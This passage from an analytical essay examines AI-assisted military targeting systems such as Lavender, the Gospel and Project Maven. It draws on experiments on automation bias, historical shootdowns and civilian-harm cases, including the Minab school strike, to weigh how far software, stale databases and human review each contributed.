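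The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data showing that 83% of the Palestinians Israeli forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. This figure can't serve as an error rate for Lavender because it would include relatives and neighbours who died beside a correctly identified member of an armed group, as well as people killed in attacks that didn't involve the system. The essay argues that AI amplified existing failures in how the army chose and approved targets, and adds that Israel has extended its use of AI tools to southern Lebanon.

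### The Gospel and buildings

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reported that the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets, generated more potential targets than ever. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the system produced 100 targets in one day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, compared with 50 per year before that. These figures count proposed targets and don't show how many the army struck.

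The IDF is more open about the Gospel than about Lavender. It says the Gospel suggests physical objects that are more likely to have a military affiliation, and that an analyst must investigate each suggestion. It therefore acknowledges using software to infer the likely military affiliation of buildings, which it denies doing for people.

A building is easier to check than a person because it stays in one place and staff can photograph it again, consult records or watch who goes in. Staff may still have to infer what it is used for, as they infer what a truck is carrying. If the only reason to suspect a house is that a wrongly marked man lives there, new photographs of the house won't expose the mistake.

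## Why operators accept a wrong ranking

An operator who watched the nine vehicles for long enough would probably see children in the trucks and take the convoy off the list. That depends on how many seconds the operator has and what the screen has led them to expect. In experiments, military personnel followed wrong machine advice less often than many critics assume, but most participants could see the evidence, and some answered before they saw the machine's answer. An operator reading a target list sees the machine's answer first and may never see the evidence.

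### How a list shapes its reader's judgement

An operator who compares the first entry with the fourth is judging which matters more and assumes that both are targets. The important question about the convoy is whether it should be on the list at all.

The order also affects how people divide their time. Suppose an analyst has an hour for forty entries and spends five minutes on each of the first ten, which leaves 20 seconds for each of the other thirty. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless they come from a named source or a real case.) If missing data has pushed the rocket battery down to 35th place, the analyst has 20 seconds to notice. The convoy in first place gets five minutes, which would help the families if the analyst used that time to question the label.

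A single score can hide disagreement among the sources behind it. Suppose software averages scores from three sources, and two entries show 0.70. All three scores are 0.70 for the first entry, while the second has two scores of 0.95 and a score of 0.20 from drone video. The video may be the only source that shows passengers, so an analyst should look at it first, but nothing on the screen distinguishes the two entries.

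The label "military convoy" also encourages the analyst to look for signs of a military convoy. Suppose 80% of military columns travel close together, and so do 80% of families leaving a town by its only open road. Seeing the vehicles close together is then no evidence either way, but an analyst asked to confirm the label may still count it as support. Luggage tied to the roofs would be much more informative, but only an analyst who doubted the label would think to look for it.

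### Automation bias, anchoring and loss of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. An analyst with this bias accepts the label "military convoy, 90%" without opening the video.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first figure seen, and it affects even analysts who check the video. Suppose the video justifies a probability of only 20%. An analyst who starts from the displayed 90% and moves halfway towards the right answer will settle on 55%. A colleague's guess can have the same effect as a displayed score.

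Analysts get worse at checking the software's output when they fall out of practice. One who hasn't labelled raw video for a year may distrust the software and open the video, but still fail to tell a minibus from an armoured carrier.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when nobody reports a rocket battery that the software missed. They also discuss "moral buffering", in which an operator defers to a machine because shared responsibility is easier to bear, and "moral deskilling", a gradual loss of the ability to make ethical decisions unaided. They take these two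 ideas from earlier writers and do not test them in their own experiment.

People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

### Experiments with aircraft recognition

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing,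 and chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge makes them more discriminating. The estimate at the top of the scale is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

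The main measure counted changes of answer whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, so a change was not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

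In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers interpret as algorithm aversion.

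The 45% is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only the easier trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 of these for the cadets. But cadets should have received AI advice of any kind in only about 524 easier trials (236 cadets, five rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions). Random advice on a two-way choice would contradict the first answer about half the time. The 45% therefore seems to include many trials in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right and had no reason to change.

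A separate estimate in the paper avoids this problem because it covers only trials with wrong AI advice. The cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of these trials, compared with 18% for the other group. The difference is real, but it may not be due to military training. The cadets had scored higher in practice (77% correct, compared with 52%), and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but acknowledge that they can't prove what caused the difference.

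Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the reassuring description alone changed the cadets' behaviour. A displayed confidence of 90% could similarly sway an analyst even if the system was usually wrong.

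The cadets were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and none was responsible for a real strike. It probably matters more that participants, unlike users of a target list, committed to an answer before they saw any advice. The experiment therefore measured whether advice could change their minds, but an analyst who sees the machine's label first has no earlier judgement to defend. The experiment also could not detect omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only if they received advice.

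### Experiments with strike decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to real targeting. Its researchers built a detailed replica of a military decision support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties or much damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information.

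Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing it. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer software's recommendations to a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they notice the software's mistakes. Suppose participants approved 70% of the strikes that officers recommended and 60% of those that software recommended, but only half the recommendations in each group were sound. They would have shown algorithm aversion and still approved too many of the software's targets.

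An operator also can't be wary of AI output unless the screen shows which parts came from AI. In a fused list, one score may combine an analyst's note, a model's label and an old database entry. Extra detail could have mixed effects too. The convoy's entry might show that the vehicles are close together, on a road the enemy used last week, and linked to a phone of interest. Each statement is true, and together they could make a wary operator more willing to approve the strike.

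Participants in a study know that researchers are watching, and no commander is waiting for more targets, so the experiment can't establish how staff behave in a war. Pentagon investigators reportedly listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the Minab school strike.

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant controlled a simulated remote weapon with a mouse and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly troops. Some clips had labels like those recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones had a statistically significant effect on the decision to shoot.

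The participants may have ignored the labels because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong. The study also had only 81 people, so its margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate effect. The trainees could see the person and the object for themselves, which gave them much better evidence than an officer who sees only a name and a rating would have.

The same data also show that people can decide badly without help. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and shooting was wrong if it was a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that participants watching the sharper footage decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera. Correct labels could have prevented some of those wrong shots, but participants appear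 to have given the labels little weight.

There is less evidence on intelligence staff. A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2023), which educates American intelligence personnel, found that self-described non-experts were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when these looked different each time. Self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, so the findings may not apply to decisions about whom to attack.

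### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A crew member reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others then treated the aircraft as an F-14. Crew members told the captain that the approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship.

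The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these reports with the ship's recordings. The airliner had been climbing throughout and sending a civilian code. The inquiry concluded that stress and fixation on the task had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. The ship's Aegis combat system displayed the correct altitude and code, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, which is not strictly accurate. The case seems closer to anchoring, because a colleague's early label shaped how the crew read correct data.

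Patriot is an American air defence system that can classify an approaching object and recommend firing at it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado and killed its two crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

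The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the classification rules were too broad and that the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working. It also found that the missile crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, and say that an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed.

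The low base rate of enemy missiles made such an accident more likely. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Over that many friendly flights, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to produce at least one error.

Operators might have saved the passengers on Flight 655 by trusting the displayed data more, and the Tornado's crew by trusting the classification less. Telling them to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have made one of the two mistakes more likely. Waiting for another observation might have helped in both cases.

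### Seconds per target

The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour requires a headquarters to make one every 3.6 seconds. The earlier figure of 72 seconds per decision for a team of 20 assumes that one person handles each entry alone. If an analyst and an approver both examine every entry, each has 36 seconds per entry.

| Case | Time available | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft experiments | 7 or 10 seconds | Classify one aircraft from a picture |
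| Lavender, as reported | About 20 seconds | Confirm that the target is a man |
| Australian experiment | About 20 seconds | Watch a clip and decide whether to shoot |
| Army aim, shared by 20 people | 72 seconds | Choose or dismiss a target |
| Patriot crew and the Tornado | About 1 minute | Decide whether to fire at a supposed missile |
| Captain of the Vincennes | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Decide whether to fire at a supposed fighter |

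In twenty seconds, an officer may be able to hear whether a voice is male but can't examine why the software classified the speaker as a member of an armed group. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names on Lavender's reported list in 26 eight-hour shifts. In a footnote citing the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of operators having only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Both accounts may be partly true, since a commander who accepts a 10% error rate for a whole list has given staff little reason to spend longer on each name.

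Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues that mass-producing targets increases automation bias and may reduce human control to pressing a button. This is plausible, but the experiments provide little direct evidence for it. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study accepted advice about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both greater time pressure and aircraft that were harder to see, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear.

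More time to decide helps only if people use it to look at new information. The captain of the Vincennes had more time than any other decision-maker in the table, but his ship still shot down the airliner because the reports reaching him were wrong.

### When software leaves more time for checking

Operators would still be under pressure without the software. People also make mistakes when they have to combine radio reports, maps and video in their heads, and a good system could do that work for them. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on a US Air Force experiment from autumn 2025 in which AI tools from half a dozen companies outperformed American, British and Canadian personnel at a key part of planning military operations. The result supports using such tools for planning, but it doesn't show how well people would catch the tools' mistakes.

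Whether faster software improves checking depends on how a headquarters uses the time saved. Suppose an analyst handles 12 entries an hour, and each takes four minutes to assemble and one minute to judge. New software cuts assembly to 30 seconds.

| Entries per hour | Time per entry | Time left to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 12, before the software | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 12, with the software | 5 minutes | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
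| 40, with the software | 1 minute 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| 60, with the software | 1 minute | 30 seconds |

At up to 40 entries an hour, the analyst has at least as long to judge each one as before. At 60, the software assembles evidence eight times as fast, but the analyst has half as long to think about each entry. An army that measures success by the number of targets processed will probably end up working at the higher rate.

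More accurate software can also make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who handles 50 entries an hour with software that is right 99% of the time will encounter one mistake every two hours on average. An analyst who finds none for a week may feel that checking is a waste of time. The total number of errors could still fall because the software makes fewer, but the analyst is more likely to miss those that remain.

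The experiments suggest that people resist wrong advice best when they can see the evidence and have already formed their own view. An analyst could judge the convoy's video before seeing its label or rank, which would recreate some of those conditions. This would take longer than reading down a list, and an analyst who had lost practice might still misread the video.

Operators are also less likely to reject a wrong entry when rejecting takes more work than approving. Suppose approving an entry takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation that takes five minutes. An analyst who has 72 seconds per entry and rejects the convoy will fall about four entries behind. If a commander is also asking for more targets, as the officer B. described in Gaza, the analyst may need to be very sure about the families before taking them off the list.

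## What is known of strikes in which these systems were used

Reporters have linked Project Maven to several attacks that killed civilians, but nobody has published the score, rank or confidence figure that an operator saw in any of them. The best-documented case is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. It began with a database entry that was years out of date, and no public evidence points to a weighting error. In the other cases, it is often unclear whether the software contributed to the deaths.

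### The school at Minab

Missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school during morning lessons on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles and more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, gives three missiles and at least 165 dead, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died.

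The building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security, following the *New York Times*, says it was separated from the compound between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images suggests that the dividing walls were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

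Some descriptions place the school closer to the military. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), said in May that it was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). An Associated Press assessment that Airwars reproduces puts the school and a Guard base inside the same walled compound. These accounts are compatible if inner walls divided a larger site. A shared outer wall might also help explain why analysts kept treating the school as part of the base.

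At least one analyst noticed the change in 2019 while examining possible targets in Iran, and wrote a remark about it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database, according to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

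That report also cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. The label was older than the images, and either nobody compared the two or someone looked at the playground and still accepted the label. An analyst who opens a file headed "naval facility" has the same difficulty as one asked to confirm the label "military convoy".

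The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the Pentagon's basic records on foreign forces and installations, sent the site to Centcom with a code marking it as a military target. The New York Times (2026) reported this in March, citing people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings. Investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Centcom or whether the agency had newer information.

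According to another early account, summarised by Newser, staff had categorised the building as a factory, possibly because they confused it with a nearby arms depot. That would have been a new mistake, unlike the label "naval facility", which had once been correct. The later accounts from people close to the inquiry all describe an old military classification, which makes the factory version less likely.

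### An old database and its late replacement

The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on staff to enter changes by hand. In November 2020, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Intelligence* that the database was "unable to meet current needs".

DIA had begun developing a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019) describes a planned move from physical servers spread over several networks to cloud computing, which would automate much of the work and handle far more data. MARS would have to take in material as different as signals and text. GAO reported policy, technical and operational risks to the programme.

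MIDB and MARS now run side by side, and the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, after the strike, but still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. According to the doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved in targeting. At least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to MIDB.

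MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so an officer who checked whether the school was on the no-strike list would have relied on the same system that recorded it as a military site. The check might still have caught the error if someone had entered the school separately. But if the old classification was the only entry for the building, the school was missing from the no-strike list because of the original error, and its absence couldn't confirm that the classification was right.

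Intelligence staff had known for years that some entries were old. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. A similar effort began in 2017 for several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the most critical updates took more than a year even with new satellite images. By comparison, the United States struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, although some of those must have been newly found and had no old entry to correct.

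The shortage of targeting staff may matter as much as the software. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, described targeting as a career field that had been dying during two decades of counterterrorism. Even in 2017 he could barely fill targeting posts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

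### From an old entry to a first-day target

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials who described this to Bloomberg did not make clear whether software or staff made the recommendation.

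In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and judge how well each one fit the operation's objectives. People involved in the inquiry said that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The speed alone may not have caused the error, because staff could spend hours judging whether a naval facility is worth attacking and never check whether it is still a naval facility. But slower work would have given more people a chance to look at the site.

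Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all take part before a strike. Their reviews offer much less protection against mistakes if they all rely on one record. Just Security points out that a legal review based on DIA's old classification wouldn't have found the error. If the lawyer, the targeting officer and the commander all accept "naval facility" from the same entry, their agreement adds no evidence that the classification is correct.

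Reviewers also look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software therefore looks for changes only after a person has become suspicious. A reviewer without an older image for comparison would have had little reason to ask for this, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

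It is also unclear whether Centcom ran the optional vetting step that checks the intelligence behind a nomination. Vetting would have included reviewing new imagery and any disagreement about what the site was. Centcom did review its targets before the war, and a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping formal vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Pentagon's civilian harm specialists, whose teams had been deeply cut, did not review the site.

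CNN reported in July that commanders had received warnings about the target list. According to Common Dreams, CNN's three sources said that senior officials were sent messages warning that the intelligence behind the list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Commanders added the targets to the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT.

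If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew the data were old but didn't necessarily know this entry was wrong, because a warning about a whole list doesn't identify the bad entries. Suppose 1,000 targets carry such a warning, only ten are wrong, and an analyst needs an hour to check each target. (These numbers and those in the examples below are invented.) Twenty analysts would need 50 hours each, or just over six eight-hour days, to check the whole list. Commanders under fire might not have that long, but the United States and Israel started this war and could have allowed more time before the first strikes.

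### Whether the database or the software was at fault

In March, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed human error. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. A search of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school. The sources also said that military AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site, probably from a list that staff had compiled over decades.

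Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence was partly to blame, but that some Centcom personnel had also relied too much on the AI in Maven. These personnel expected the system to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets. It isn't clear why they expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data behind the targets or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of any fault in its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

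Palantir has an interest in this answer, but it doesn't contradict the officials' account. The software may have done everything the contract required while its users assumed it did more. Their failure to check the entry would then be an omission error. An entry without a warning looks the same whether the software checked it and found no problem or never checked it. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind targets, which suggests users couldn't previously count on such a check.

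The two explanations are therefore compatible. People let the record go out of date, and others may not have checked it because they thought the software would. Just Security suggests that Maven may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence" without creating the error. That is plausible, but it was a hypothesis when published, and officials had said that an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

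Old records caused such errors long before Maven. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Maven may have made the problem worse by helping staff process far more entries in a day, even if it was just as accurate for each target as the old process. If 1% of the entries in a database are wrong, a staff that strikes 50 a day will hit a wrong site about once every two days, while one that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about ten a day.

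The school in Minab was misclassified before any ranking took place, and staff carried the wrong record forward. There is no public evidence that image-recognition software labelled the school as military, or that a scoring rule overweighted some feature. The ranking may have worked as intended. If planners gave high priority to the Guard's naval sites, any building labelled as one would have moved up the list, and correcting the weights wouldn't have saved the school.

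### The unpublished inquiry

Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. The two main articles both carry Bloomberg's reporting and may share some sources, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. CNN's sources were also anonymous. The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said there were limits on what they could share, and people inside an inquiry may have their own views about who should take the blame. The changes to the building are much better established, because anyone can examine the commercial satellite images.

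Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead the investigation, and Centcom received it for review in April. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The next day, President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 24 July and published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), raised the outdated DIA data and the analyst's 2019 concern.

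The military delayed an intelligence review of the strike on a school in Iran, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. CNN's sources called the lack of a full review unprecedented for such a prominent strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation, which is separate from the intelligence review, had been nearly complete for months.

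No published version had appeared by late November 2026. CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* reported that month that the United States had not directly accepted responsibility for the attack. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026) wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been stated. UN investigators have published their own findings, but these mainly concern whether the attack was lawful.

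The Pentagon's report could settle several points that the leaks leave open. Maven's records might show who recommended the site, what the screen displayed and whether anyone opened the imagery. Without those records, it is hard to tell whether overreliance on Maven was a major cause or only one of many reasons nobody checked.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Helicopters attacked their vehicle. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand.

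Most of the American surveillance focused on the compound. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

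If this account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the error came when someone judged it to be a threat. No public evidence shows that Maven made that judgement. Whether a detection saves soldiers or leads to the deaths of farm workers may depend on how people interpret it.

Better detection can also put more civilians at risk. Suppose 20 vehicles are near a raid, 2 of them hostile, and people spot half of each kind while software spots them all. The software finds one more hostile vehicle than people do, but also nine more civilian ones. The extra information helps a commander who can examine each vehicle carefully, but one who has only moments to decide, and knows that the enemy leader is nearby, may treat any approaching vehicle as a threat.

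The Barisha strike is limited evidence about Maven because the claim about Maven's role comes from one book, and there is no public record of what label or score the software gave the vehicle. The case still shows why a test that counts only correct detections can miss a fatal error.

### The strike at al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike, at al-Qaim in western Iraq, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

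Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. If they also helped identify the car, al-Rawi may be the first civilian whom any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*.

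Centcom's spokesperson told the investigators that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

The answers aren't strictly contradictory, but the second makes the first much less informative. "No indication" is good evidence that nobody used AI only if its use would have left a record. Suppose investigators would find such a record in 90% of AI-assisted strikes. Finding none would then reduce even odds that AI had played a part to about 9%. If they would find a record in only 5% of such strikes, finding none would leave the probability at about 49%. (Both figures assume that investigators never find such a record for a strike without AI.)

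Airwars has examined hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that investigated the technology used to select the target. The assessments are mainly meant to establish whether an attack harmed civilians. The military may be unable to calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes, even for its own use, because it would need to know which strikes AI assisted.

Labeling AI-generated intelligence could improve the records of strikes. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure would help future investigators if it stayed attached when staff copied the intelligence into a target folder, but at Minab even a human analyst's written remark didn't reach the folder.

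Even proof that Maven selected the car wouldn't show that the software made a mistake. Al-Rawi was standing beside the car, and the public account doesn't identify who the military meant to hit. The car may have been a correctly identified target, in which case the failure was in checking who was nearby. Or the software or an analyst may have wrongly labelled a civilian car. The military's admission that it killed a civilian is consistent with both explanations.

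### Somalia before and after Maven

Comparing many strikes could reveal a pattern that single cases can't. In December 2017, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. Its developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

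Airwars counted American strikes and civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. The last row of the table shows civilian deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 139% |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 | 216% |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 32% |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. A faster targeting system might have made more strikes possible, but a political decision to fight harder could also explain the increase.

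The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia during these years. Looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, for example by letting commanders attack when less certain that no civilians were present. Since both changes affected the same campaign, a simple comparison of the two periods can't separate their effects.

Chance could also explain much of the difference in deaths per strike. If each death were an independent event and the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. Deaths in air strikes aren't independent, because one missile can kill a whole family, so large chance differences are more likely than that. A single strike that killed 19 civilians would be enough to produce the entire rise.

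Maven also may not have assisted all 153 later strikes. The military keeps the number of assisted strikes secret, and analysts in Somalia quickly stopped using the first version because it produced so many false detections. If Maven contributed to only a few strikes, it could hardly have caused most of the increase. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but Centcom's answers about al-Qaim suggest that the records needed for this may not exist.

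The Somalia figures therefore don't show that Maven increased civilian deaths. They also don't support the claim that it made strikes more precise, since the death rate didn't fall. Shabibi's subheading, which refers to "no evidence that it reduced harm", describes the result more accurately than a headline that links the introduction of AI to increased harm. However, the totals would look the same if Maven had prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused others.

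### A human misidentification in Kabul

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that people can make a similar error without a ranked list. During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, staff followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

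Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the Kabul strike and in November 2021 attributed it to errors in execution, confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. He did not blame AI in his public findings, so critics have no good basis for citing the strike as an AI failure.

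Staff had intelligence about a white Toyota, a common car in Kabul. If the attacker were certain to drive one, but 10,000 other people in the city did too, any white Toyota would match the report, yet the odds would be 10,000 to 1 against its driver being the attacker. The car's movements added to the suspicion, but people who already expected a bomb could easily misread errands and the loading of containers.

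Said also found that video showed a child in the area two minutes before the strike. The staff had watched the car all day but missed the child.

At Minab, the staff seem to have had too little recent evidence, or not to have examined it. The staff watching Kabul had hours of live video but misunderstood it. Software that compared old records with new images might have caught the error at Minab, but it would have done little to prevent the one in Kabul. There, someone who hadn't followed the car all day and looked only for signs of civilians might have had a better chance of noticing the child.

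## Separating collection, analysis and approval

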